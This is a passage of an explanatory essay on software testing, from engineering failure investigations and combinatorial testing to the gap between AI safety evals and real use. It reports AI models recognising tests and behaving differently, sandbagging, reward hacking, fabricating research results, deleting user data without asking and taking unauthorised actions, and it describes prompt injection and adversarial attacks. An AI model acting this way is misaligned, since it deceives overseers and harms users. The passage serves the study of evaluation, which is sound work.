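The missing tests would have taken very different amounts of effort. Putting Ariane's guidance unit through a simulated flight needed special equipment, and running a full Starliner mission would have occupied a laboratory for more than a day. Both are intensive tests of nearly complete systems. For CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, one well-chosen input would have been enough, and an ordinary suite could have included it. Starliner's clock error falls in between because either a full run or a single comparison would have found it. The cases therefore support testing with real components and realistic data more clearly than they support a long final test campaign.

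### Why the missing test looks obvious afterwards

All these accounts begin with a known fault. Lions and the board say they traced events backward from the destruction of the rocket. This is a sound way to find a cause, but it makes the right test look easier to choose than it was. Mulholland made the same point about Starliner, saying that it is easy to see what the team should have done "because we uncovered an error".

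Suppose a team can think of 200 further tests before a launch, each taking a week, and one of them would reveal a fatal fault. Afterwards, an investigator sees that the team skipped a one-week test that would have found the fault. But the team had no way to tell which test mattered. If it ran them in random order, it would need about 100 weeks on average to reach the right one.

None of the four investigations counts the other tests that engineers could reasonably have proposed and that would have found nothing. CrowdStrike's account is a partial exception, because the company checked its other forms after the outage and found that none supplied the wrong number of values. The check would have been worth running before July 2024, but it would have found a fault in only one form.

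The objection that a test is obvious only in hindsight is weaker when engineers could have stated the test as a general rule without knowing about the fault. "Try a specific value in every field" is such a rule, and it would have required only 21 tests for CrowdStrike's new form, 20 of which would have passed. Ariane's engineers had already reduced the problem to three unprotected variables, so they could have checked all three against the new trajectory. A rule that would have led Cloudflare's engineers from a change in database permissions to the file of bot features is harder to state, but testing each limit with a value just above it would have exposed the crash.

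Evidence from before the failure is even more convincing. The Ariane project had planned to include the real guidance units in its simulations because it recognised their importance. *Boeing defends Starliner space capsule ground tests after problematic debut flight* reports that members of NASA's safety panel were surprised that Boeing had not run a full end-to-end test. This suggests that experts considered such a test normal practice, but they expressed surprise only after the flight.

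The accounts may also overstate how certain we can be about what a test would have found. The Ariane board concluded that the fault "would have been exposed" by the equipment test, but wrote only that the full-flight simulation could have detected the failure. Someone would still have had to use the right trajectory and recognise the result as a fault rather than a problem with the test equipment.

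Four famous failures can't show how often testing in segments or with stand-ins is dangerous, because nobody writes a report when engineers test this way and have no accident. They also can't show how common each cause is among failures in general.

Adding the test that was missing last time also does little to catch other kinds of fault. The third problem on Starliner's first flight was radio interference that repeatedly disrupted communications with the ground, which a longer software simulation would probably not have revealed. Boeing rehearsed the whole mission in its software laboratory before the next flight, as the investigators had recommended. When Starliner first carried astronauts, in 2024, it ran into hardware failures and gaps in the qualification of its parts, according to Military Aerospace's *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026).

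## Studies of many failures in service

Researchers who classify hundreds of failures in the same way can estimate how many came from rare combinations of conditions and how many a simple test would have caught, which they can't do by investigating a single failure. They can also compare severe failures with milder ones.

The results depend on which failures get into the records. Suppose half of all failures have simple triggers and half have complicated ones. If developers can explain 80% of the simple cases but only 40% of the complicated ones, two-thirds of the explained failures will have simple triggers. Like individual investigations, failure records leave out the times a system handled a problem successfully.

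### How rarely most faults strike

In 1984, Edward Adams of IBM published a study of faults in nine of the company's software products. He wanted to know whether customers should install repairs for faults that had not yet affected them. He assumed that each fault causes failures at random, at its own average rate per hour of running time, and used service records to estimate how these rates varied.

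A single installation would encounter each of about a third of the faults only about once in 5,000 years of running. At most a few percent of the faults occurred as often as once in five years, but these caused most of the failures. The lowest rates are estimates from a statistical model, not direct observations.

Suppose a product has 34 faults that each strike once in 5,000 years and 2 that each strike once in five years. The table compares a test laboratory that runs ten machines all year with 10,000 customers who do the same, before anyone fixes any of the faults.

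| | Failures a year from the 34 rare faults | Failures a year from the 2 common faults |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with 10 machines | 0.07 | 4 |
| 10,000 customers | 68 | 4,000 |

Testers in the laboratory would need 500 years on average to see any particular rare fault, while the customers together would encounter each one about twice a year. Running the same tests for a few more months before release would hardly help. To find these faults, testers have to create the conditions that trigger them.

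Adams concluded that most of the benefit of preventive repairs comes from fixing the few common faults, which customers find early. Because repairs can introduce new faults, he thought that once a product had been in use for some hundreds of months in total, the typical customer should usually wait for a fault to strike before installing the repair. This advice is based on how often faults strike rather than how much damage they do, so a rare fault that destroys data may still be worth repairing in advance.

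### How many conditions must combine

A large group of customers also uses a product in more varied ways than a laboratory does. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) describes software that runs for months without trouble and then fails when usage jumps, because new customers enter combinations of values that nobody had entered before.

*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) examined how many conditions have to combine to trigger a failure. If a microwave oven fails only when the power is on "High" and the time is 20 minutes, the number is two. The paper analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies, including one of recalled medical devices. The 2010 guide adds data on network security. The table shows the share of failures that a given number of conditions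 or fewer could trigger.

| Conditions | Medical devices | Network security | Web browser | Web server | NASA data system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 17% | 29% | 42% | 68% |
| 2 | 97% | 62% | 76% | 70% | 93% |
| 3 | 99% | 87% | 95% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 | 100% | 98% | 97% | 96% | 100% |
| 5 | | 100% | 99% | 96% | |
| 6 | | | 100% | 100% | |

Only the medical devices and the network security software were finished products in use. The other failures came from software still in development. The data don't settle whether failures in finished products need more conditions to trigger them. They might, because testing should already have removed the failures that are easy to trigger. The network security products fit this pattern, but the medical devices don't.

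The medical figures also cover only 109 of 342 software recalls, because the other records had too little detail to count the conditions. If complicated failures are harder to explain, the missing recalls may include more of them. For the browser and server, the researchers sometimes couldn't tell whether a condition was necessary and counted it anyway, which would make those failures look more complicated than they were.

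A failure that needs only one condition can still be severe and easy to miss. Kuhn and colleagues put the loss of Ariane 5 in this group, because it required only a higher horizontal speed than earlier rockets had reached. Another example is the warship USS Yorktown, which was disabled when a zero in one database field led to a division by zero that crashed its network. The averaging function has the same division-by-zero fault.

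### Testing pairs and triples of settings

If most failures involve only a few conditions, testers can test every small combination of conditions instead of running every possible test. This method is called combinatorial testing.

A word processor with ten text effects, such as bold and italic, each on or off, has 2^10 = 1,024 possible combinations of settings. If a failure depends on only two settings, testers need to cover just the pairs. Ten settings form 45 pairs, and each pair has four states (both on, both off, or either one on alone), which makes 180 cases. Every test covers 45 of these cases, one for each pair, so a few tests can cover them all.

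Six tests are enough. In the table, the settings are A to J, 1 means on and 0 means off.

| Test | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
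| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Test 1 has every setting off, so it covers the case where both settings in a pair are off. Each setting is on in three of the other five tests, and no two settings are on in the same three. Any two groups of three out of five overlap, so for every pair, some test has both settings on. Because the groups differ, each setting is also on in some test where the other is off.

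These six tests can miss a failure that depends on three settings. For example, no test has A, B and J all on. Ten on/off settings form 120 triples, each with eight possible combinations, which makes 960 cases. An earlier article also called *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Lei and Kacker, 2008) lists 13 tests that cover all 960.

The number of tests rises steeply with the size of the combinations covered but slowly with the total number of settings. With 20 settings of five values each, their method needs 444 tests to cover all groups of three and 3,019 to cover all groups of four. With 30 settings, it needs 3,749 tests to cover all groups of four.

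Kuhn and his co-authors also tried the method on part of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using 41 versions with planted faults. Tests of all pairs of values detected 53% of the faults, and tests of combinations of up to five values detected all of them. Covering combinations of up to six values took 17,000 tests. A computer ran these in a few minutes, but the researchers first had to write a formal specification of the system to supply the correct results.

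Testers also have to choose which values to combine, picking a few representative ones for a setting that can hold any whole number. If they choose 1, 10 and 100 for the count in the averaging function, no combination will reveal the missing check for zero. In *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes testing all combinations of four to six values as "effectively exhaustive", but accepts that this testing can't guarantee finding every defect.

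The method is also less suitable when the order of events matters. A test can have two settings on without showing what happens when a user switches one on before the other. NIST researchers have developed a separate method that covers different orders of events.

### Failures in large distributed systems

In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied five widely used systems that store or process data across many computers: Cassandra, HBase, the Hadoop Distributed File System (HDFS), Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. Order matters a great deal in these systems, which should keep working when individual computers, called nodes, fail.

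The researchers drew 198 failures at random from the projects' bug databases. They included only failures since 2010 that the developers had confirmed and rated major or worse. They excluded cases where the same developer had reported the problem and taken on the repair, since these probably came from the developers' own testing. They classed 48 of the failures as catastrophic, meaning all or most users lost normal access to the system or their data.

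Most of the failures had complicated triggers. In 77% of cases, at least two events had to occur, and in 88% of those the order mattered. One HDFS failure required three events:

1. A user uploaded a file while only one storage node was running. HDFS put the file in a queue for a second copy and recorded its version as 100.
2. The user added data to the file. The version on the node became 101, but the queue still listed 100.
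3. A second storage node started. HDFS asked the first node to copy version 100, and the node refused because it had version 101.

HDFS never made the second copy, so the file could be lost if the first node failed. Each of the three events is routine. HDFS would have made the copy if the second node had started before the user added data.

The failures were easier to reproduce than one would expect from these triggers. Three or fewer events were enough to cause 90% of them, and three or fewer nodes were enough for 98%. 74% of the failures would occur every time the right events happened in the right order. Yuan and colleagues concluded that developers could reproduce 153 of the 198 failures (77%) with a unit test.

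This figure needs two qualifications. The researchers reproduced only 73 failures, so for at least 80 of the 153 they relied on other evidence, such as bug reports and code. They also use "unit test" broadly. Their example starts three processes that act as a small cluster, simulates a node that has lost its connection, and checks whether any data has disappeared. Many engineers would call this an integration test, but it still runs on one computer and could go into a standard suite.

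### Faulty error handling

In 44 of the 48 catastrophic failures (92%), the software detected an error that need not have been serious, but the error handler, the code that responds to the error, was wrong. Faulty error handling contributed to only 25% of the other failures. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the study.

| Problem behind the catastrophic failure | Failures |
|---|---|
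| Handler ignored the error or only recorded it in a log | 12 |
| Handler shut down the whole system over a minor error | 4 |
| Handler was unfinished and contained a note such as "TODO" | 1 |
| Handler was wrong in a way that any test running it would expose | 11 |
| Handler was wrong in a situation the developers had not anticipated | 16 |
| Error handling was not at fault | 4 |

In one HDFS failure, a brief problem at a central node shut down every storage node. Each storage node had to register with the central node when it started. The developers meant a storage node to shut down if its software version was incompatible, but the handler they wrote shut it down after any error. A tester could check for this fault without a cluster by replacing the central node with a stand-in that returns an unrelated error, then checking that the storage node keeps running.

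In one MapReduce failure, the error handler logged a message but had only a "TODO" comment where the cleanup code should have been. When a rare restart triggered the handler, jobs hung, and the user who reported the problem had to log in to about 4,000 nodes to stop them.

Yuan and colleagues argue that simple testing of error handlers could have revealed the faults behind 28 of the 48 catastrophic failures (58%), shown in the first four rows of the table. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be from about 44% to 71%. "Testing" is a loose description, because a reviewer or an automatic checker could find the mistakes behind 17 of the 28 by reading the code. A test that ran an empty handler might still pass unless it also checked for lost data or other damage. The other 11 are the only failures for which the researchers claim that running the handler would have been enough.

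They built a checker called Aspirator to look for the three kinds of mistake in the first three rows. If developers had used it and fixed what it found, they could have prevented a third of the catastrophic failures in the four systems written in Java. Aspirator took less than 15 seconds to check each of nine distributed systems. Although most of the systems' developers already used other checkers, it found 121 new bugs and 379 questionable practices, along with 115 false alarms. The researchers reported 171 of these cases to the developers, who confirmed or fixed 143 and rejected 17. Some of the confirmed cases might never have caused a failure.

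One HBase error handler was empty except for the comment "Will never happen". The code it protected added 1 to a time value, then reported an error if the result was smaller than the original. The result could be smaller if the value was already the largest the number format could hold. When Yuan and colleagues ran Aspirator on its own code, they found five empty handlers.

The 92% figure may not apply to other kinds of software. The systems studied are meant to survive the failure of a node, so an outage of the whole system usually means that a recovery step also failed. Yuan and colleagues cite an earlier study of IBM's MVS operating system, in which faulty error recovery caused 36% of high-impact failures. HBase also accounted for 21 of the 48 catastrophic failures, so its developers' habits had a large effect on the result.

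### Rare in use but easy to reproduce

Adams's results are compatible with those of Yuan and colleagues, although the first seem to favour intensive testing and the second seem to favour simple tests. Adams estimated how often a fault causes a failure in normal use, whereas Yuan and colleagues asked how hard it is to reproduce a failure once someone knows the trigger. On one machine, a network connection might fail at the moment that triggers a fault only once in thousands of years, but a tester who knows the trigger can simulate it in seconds.

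Choosing what to simulate is harder. If testers can choose from 900 specific events, such as writing to a particular file or restarting a particular node, there are 900^3 = 729 million ordered sequences of three events, and only a few might reveal a fault. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend starting from the error handlers and working backwards to a test that reaches each one. The version of HDFS they checked had 2,652 handlers. Testing them all is still a lot of work, but developers can list the handlers without knowing which are faulty, and they can test each new one as they write it.

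The projects' developers already had the means to run such tests, including unit tests, automatic code checkers and tools that inject random errors, but the faults still escaped. Random injection is more intensive than testing one handler at a time, but it can miss a handler that runs only after a rare sequence of events. For the 11 catastrophic failures that any test of the handler would have exposed, a simple test of that handler would have worked better than a larger number of random injections.

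The 16 failures that developers had not anticipated are better evidence for intensive testing. In one of them, a client computer with faulty memory read blocks from HDFS and wrongly concluded that almost all of them were damaged. It reported this to the central node, which marked the blocks as permanently corrupted without checking the stored copies, and every user lost access to the data. A test that runs the handler with one genuinely damaged block would pass. To find the fault, a tester would have to imagine a client that sends many false reports, or use a method that generates such behaviour without anyone thinking of it.

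## How AI models behave in tests and in real use

Once developers know what triggers a failure in a distributed system, they can usually reproduce it with a small test, because the software does the same thing whether or not anyone is testing it. An AI model, however, responds to everything in its input, including signs that the situation is artificial, so a test can change the behaviour that evaluators want to measure. Even when that doesn't happen, the tasks in an eval differ from what users ask the model to do.

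### How static evals differ from use

OpenAI often writes a static eval after finding a particular failure, then runs it on each new model to see whether the failure has become rarer or come back. The evals for its GPT-6.2 models check, for example, whether an agent carries on after being explicitly refused permission, hides a problem from the user or takes destructive actions. Because the company designs the test situations to provoke misbehaviour, a 5% failure rate in one of these evals doesn't mean 5% of real tasks will go wrong.

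Real tasks can be much longer than test tasks. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking an unwanted action at each step. A ten-step test would contain at least one such action about 1% of the time, and a thousand-step job about 63%. The chance per step may also rise as the job goes on, since OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs.

Users' instructions can be less clear than an evaluator's. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a conversation in which a user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete selected data. The request could have meant clearing certain cells or removing whole rows. ChatGPT chose whole rows without asking or suggesting a backup, and the user reported losing all their data.

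Many evals of customer-service agents use a second model to play the customer. Hindustan Times' *When AI plays the customer* describes a Carnegie Mellon University experiment in which researchers compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people who acted out 165 airline and retail tasks. As a customer, GPT-4o was far more polite than the people, and only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of theirs. The agents scored higher with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people, so those tests overstated the agents' performance.

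Evals also replace real tools and files with artificial ones, much as unit tests use test doubles. If a simulated tool gives an inconsistent answer, the agent may fail for a reason that no user would encounter. The agent may also detect from the inconsistency that it is being tested. OpenAI warns that the next generation of models may easily identify an environment as artificial even if it seemed realistic to the previous one.

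### Measuring evaluation awareness

Researchers measure a model's recognition of tests in several ways, and the results aren't interchangeable.

| Method | What researchers do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | Show the model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test | The model might never have raised the question itself |
| Reading its reasoning | Count the runs in which the model writes that it is in a test | Misses recognition that the model doesn't put into words |
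| Reading its internal activity | Train a simple classifier to tell test-like from real contexts | The signal may have no effect on behaviour |
| Changing its internal activity | Suppress or strengthen the signal and compare behaviour | The change may disturb something else |

Needham and colleagues used the first method in an early experiment. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, they gave nine models 1,000 transcripts, half from evals and half from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools. Human reviewers scored 0.996 on the agent transcripts, which suggests that the artificial ones were easy to spot. All the models answered "test" too often. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and *EvalDetectBench* (2026) applied a revised version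 of the method to newer ones.

The second method depends on sentences such as "This appears to be a test" in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) uses a judge model to rate each conversation out of 10. A conversation gets a 10 if the model states without prompting that it is in a test and explains how it knows. It gets at least 7 if the model describes the situation as role play or fiction. The judge does not count information the tester had already disclosed.

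A model can recognise a test without saying so in its output. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) therefore distinguishes between recognising an evaluation, stating that recognition and acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) adds that superficial formatting can also change a model's output, even if the model has no general internal signal for tests.

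These distinctions matter more as models improve. OpenAI reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company also raises the possibility of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

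### An eval that made models look worse

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), two OpenAI researchers, studied how agents respond when they come across a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, they report that all six models did worse in a safety eval than in comparable decisions from real use. This is the reverse of the usual fear, which is that a model will recognise a safety test, behave well, and then behave worse in real use.

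The Argentine news site Infobae reports results from an eval that tested whether agents respect warnings, and from anonymised real sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Depending on the model, the success rate was 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the eval than in real sessions. Hsu and Arnesen used the models' written reasoning to measure awareness of being evaluated. The reasoning included mentions of being in an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of eval runs, but also in 4.6% to 23.5% of real sessions. Most of the mentions in real sessions were presumably mistakes, although some users do run their own tests.

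Success depended heavily on what the model took the eval to be testing:

| Objective the model inferred | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Respecting warnings (correct) | 61.3% |
| Resisting malicious instructions (wrong) | 22.8% |
| All eval runs | 46.1% |

An agent can understandably mistake a genuine warning for a prompt injection test. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a file or web page in the hope that an agent will follow them, and a well-behaved agent should ignore them. Suppose an agent has to tidy a folder and finds a note telling it not to delete one of the files. It will leave the file alone if it takes the note for a genuine warning, but it may delete the file if it believes the note was planted to test whether it ignores such instructions.

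The success rates in the table don't prove that the agents' guesses about the purpose of the eval caused the result, because a clearer warning could be easier to respect and also make that purpose easier to guess. Hsu and Arnesen therefore changed what they told the agents. Telling them only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them the correct objective raised the success rate substantially, and telling them a wrong one lowered it substantially. The models with the largest gaps between eval and use also named a wrong objective most often.

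This is good evidence that a model's interpretation of an eval can change its score, but it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from interpretation. Infobae reports that the researchers describe their matching of eval runs with real cases as approximate. The eval cases may simply have been harder, since developers design such tests to provoke failures.

An eval that is too pessimistic could lead a company to delay a safe model or spend months fixing a fault that occurs only in the test. The error is not a safety margin, though, because the same experiment implies that an eval with an obvious purpose can also raise a model's score without making the model any safer in use. Developers who then train the model until it passes may partly be teaching it to recognise the eval's purpose, which would be another form of test-suite overfitting.

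According to OpenAI, models that scored higher on the eval also tended to do better in real use, so the eval was still somewhat useful for comparing them. But six models are a small sample. They form 15 pairs, and a random ranking would put at least 12 of them in the right order about 7% of the time. The gap between eval score and real-use success also varied by model, which limits what a developer can conclude from small differences in score. For example, a model that scores 50% in the eval with a gap of 10 points would succeed 60% of the time in real use. A model that scores 40% with a gap of 37 points would succeed 77% of the time, so the eval would rank the two in the wrong order.

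### When recognising a test improves behaviour

Anthropic has found evidence that one of its models behaved better because it recognised that it was being tested. In a system card quoted in a forum thread by Ivanov, the company describes finding a pattern in the model's internal activity that distinguishes testing from ordinary conversation. When researchers suppressed this pattern during automated audits of the model's behaviour, the model mentioned less often that it was being tested and misbehaved moderately more.

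Suppressing random patterns had a much smaller effect, so the increase probably didn't come only from interfering with the model. But suppressing other patterns linked to evaluation awareness also had much smaller effects, and it isn't clear why this one mattered more. Anthropic notes that even with the pattern suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Claude Sonnet 4.5, though more than Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The comparison is uneven because the researchers didn't suppress evaluation awareness in the other three models.

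Hsu and Arnesen counted what models wrote about being tested, then varied what they told the models about the eval, whereas Anthropic directly altered a signal inside the model. The results are compatible if a model that recognises a test tries to do what it thinks the examiner wants. It can easily guess that it should behave well in a general audit of behaviour, but in the eval on warnings it could mistake a warning it should respect for a trap. No experiment appears to have tested this explanation on both evals with the same model.

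A model's behaviour in tests may also depend on what it learned about tests in training. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that rewarded cheating. On alignment tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary version. But when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible, they could get it to do harmful things it otherwise refused.

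*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* proposes a single number for such effects, the "safety validity gap":

```
SVG = |S1 − S2|
```

S1 and S2 are a model's scores on the same safety measure in two contexts that have the same meaning but differ in how much they resemble a test. To check that the method works, the researchers also run harmless prompts, where the gap between the scores should be close to zero. The gap is an absolute value, so it doesn't show which score is higher, and someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know that. For example, a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests in a test and 70% in use has the same gap as one with those figures reversed.

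### Replaying real conversations with a new model

One way to make a test more realistic is to start from what users actually wrote. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with an earlier model and remove identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
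3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Have other models search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and count the known kinds.
5. After release, count the same kinds of misbehaviour in real conversations and compare.

A company can forecast how often a new model will misbehave in real use by testing it on a sample from the operational profile, meaning the mix of inputs users send. It can approximate that profile from its records of an earlier model's conversations. If 20 of 100,000 simulated replies contain a particular kind of misbehaviour, the forecast for real use is also 20 in 100,000.

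Williams and colleagues applied the method to models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. They compared it with an older type of eval that consists of real prompts chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. The comparison covered types of disallowed content, such as sexual material, for which both methods gave a prediction. When one of these types became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time and the older eval 54%, which is little better than chance. For changes of that size across all types of misbehaviour, the simulation was correct 84% of the time.

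The strictest test was on GPT-5.4, because the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. The simulation gave better estimates than the older eval for 6 of 9 categories. Overall, it did no better than assuming that each type of misbehaviour would stay as common as in the previous model. That assumption works well when little changes between releases, but the simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

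The simulation's worst error concerned "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking that first appeared in GPT-5.1. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations in the simulated environment. The large errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that respond differently. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Starliner's emulator had the same kind of mismatch between test and use, which is probably easier to fix than a change in what users ask.

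The replayed conversations also produced rates of evaluation awareness much closer to those in real use than traditional evals did, but they don't remove the problem entirely because the tools are still simulated.

GPT-5 Thinking graded both the simulated and the real replies, so the forecasts have the same weakness as any test that relies on one way of judging results. If GPT-5 Thinking misses some kind of misbehaviour, it will miss it in both sets, and an inaccurate forecast can look accurate. The simulation also covers only one reply at a time, and the main study excluded business customers, conversations with attached files and Codex sessions.

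Any sample of normal use can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues expected to be able to detect a new type of misbehaviour if it occurred at a rate of about 3 in 100,000 or higher.

Simulated deployment can show a developer, before release, which of the more frequent failures to expect. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that OpenAI used this method to examine GPT-5.6 Sol. In about 1 in 400 coding tasks from the company's own employees, the model did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as making up research results. A set of 100 tasks drawn from the same mix would contain no such case about 78% of the time, so even a perfectly realistic eval of that size would usually miss the problem.

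### Using failures in real use to write new evals

Developers can also look for failures after release. In Sheahan's method at OpenAI, a model searches past conversations for ones in which the user becomes more upset or frustrated, then checks whether ChatGPT did something wrong. ChatGPT was roughly twice as likely to break the company's rules for model behaviour in these conversations as in others, so a reviewer would need to read only about half as many to find a violation.

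The method doesn't require a list of possible failures. In one case, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to finish work in the background, which it couldn't do, and the user waited for hours. In another, it ended almost every message with the same offer of further help until the user told it to stop. Each message was harmless, so an eval that graded replies one at a time would have passed them all. Sheahan's reviewing models sometimes found problems that the users had apparently missed, but a failure that leaves the user content is still less likely to be noticed. The method also finds a failure only after someone has experienced it.

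A limited trial reduces the harm from failures that evals miss. When OpenAI let some of its staff use a model built to work alone for very long periods, the model took unauthorised actions that the existing evals had not revealed, and the company suspended access. OpenAI then wrote new evals based on these incidents, on the principle that evals should match the mix and length of tasks in real use.

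OpenAI reports that improving the model's results on the new evals led to safer behaviour in use. This suggests that the evals measured something relevant, but the company gives no figures and doesn't compare how well the old and new evals predicted later behaviour. It also trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that could pause its work, and these changes may explain part of the improvement. Like reused held-out tests, the new evals will become less informative if developers keep training models to pass them.

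### The Transluce assessment

Most of the evidence on the gap between OpenAI's evals and real use of its models comes from OpenAI, because outsiders can't see its users' conversations or its internal evals. Sheahan and Carroll partly got around this by using public chat data, but Williams and colleagues found that forecasts from such data were less accurate than those from OpenAI's own records.

In November 2026 the nonprofit research lab Transluce announced that it would examine some of OpenAI's internal evals. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff would work at the company for six weeks from early December to study how well the evals capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. They would use the evals themselves, records of earlier runs and the written reasoning of several models. Transluce has not yet published any results and plans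 a fuller assessment in early 2027.

Under the terms, Transluce has editorial control and receives no payment from OpenAI. However, OpenAI approves the staff who take part, decides on requests for further access and can ask for the removal of confidential information. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of Transluce and three other assessors but argues that the arrangement doesn't meet OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish those results, which will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

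## Adversarial testing of AI models before release

Evals and simulated deployments measure how often a model fails on cases that someone chose or sampled beforehand. Adversarial testers search for cases where the model fails, using what they learn from each attempt to choose the next one. A model can do very well on evals and simulated deployments but still do badly under adversarial testing.

### Average performance and the worst case

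Suppose each input x turns up in use with probability q(x), and the model fails on it with probability p(x). Then:

```
average failure rate = sum of q(x) × p(x)
worst case = the largest p(x) among the inputs a tester can try
```

One hypothetical model, A, fails at random on 1% of attempts, whatever the input. Another, B, always fails on 1 input in 10,000 and never on any other.

| | Model A | Model B |
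|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 1% | 0.01% |
| Chance that 100 randomly chosen tests all pass | 37% | 99% |
| Failure rate on the worst input | 1% | 100% |

Suppose Model A fails at random on 1% of attempts, whatever the input, while Model B fails on only 1 in 10,000 inputs but fails on those every time. In a standard test suite, Model B would look 100 times as reliable. But a tester who finds one of its bad inputs can make it fail every time. A tester who makes 100 attempts on Model A has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure, but can't improve those odds by learning from earlier attempts.

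Even a fixed list of hostile prompts is a static eval, so it can't build on a partial success the way an adaptive tester or a fuzzer with feedback can.

### A weak player that beat KataGo

The best-studied example comes from the board game Go. By 2022, the program KataGo was stronger than the best human players. It had learned by playing millions of games against itself, so its opponent was strong but always shared its blind spots.

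In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. They kept KataGo fixed while the adversary played it repeatedly and learned which moves led to wins. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength.

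Human amateurs could easily beat the adversary at Go. It beat KataGo by steering games towards a kind of position that KataGo misjudged and that good players almost never create. Giving KataGo more time to think helped only a little. It still lost 72% of the games when it examined ten million positions before each move. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, studied the weakness and then beat a bot based on KataGo in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

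KataGo's record accurately reflected its strength in ordinary play, and more games of the same kind would have done little to reveal its fault. The adversary found the fault because it could practise against the real program without limit. The case shows that a program can perform very well on average and still have a fault that a much weaker opponent can trigger almost at will. This failure was not critical, since losing at Go harms nobody.

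KataGo's developers began training it on the kind of position that gave it trouble. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others by training a new adversary against each defended program.

| Defence | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|
| Training KataGo on examples of the troublesome positions | 91% |
| Nine rounds of training an adversary, then retraining KataGo to beat it | 81% |
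| A new program built on a different type of neural network | 78% |

Some defences worked against the adversaries researchers already knew about, so developers who retested only with those would have concluded that they had fixed the fault. A new adversary served as a held-out test. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the original weakness, so retraining had taught the programs to handle particular examples without removing the underlying misjudgement.

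Go should be an easy case for a defender because its rules are exact and the final position shows who won. A tester of language models has neither advantage. The partial repairs to the Go program still had some value, because an attacker who has to search again needs more computing time and continued access to the program.

### How an automated auditor works

Testing a language model this way used to require people who would talk to it for hours. Developers now give much of the work to an auditor, which is another language model with instructions and tools for investigating the one under test, called the target. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, describe such systems as an increasingly common part of testing before release. A typical audit goes as follows:

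1. A researcher gives the auditor a concern in ordinary language, such as "does the model spend more than it is allowed to?"
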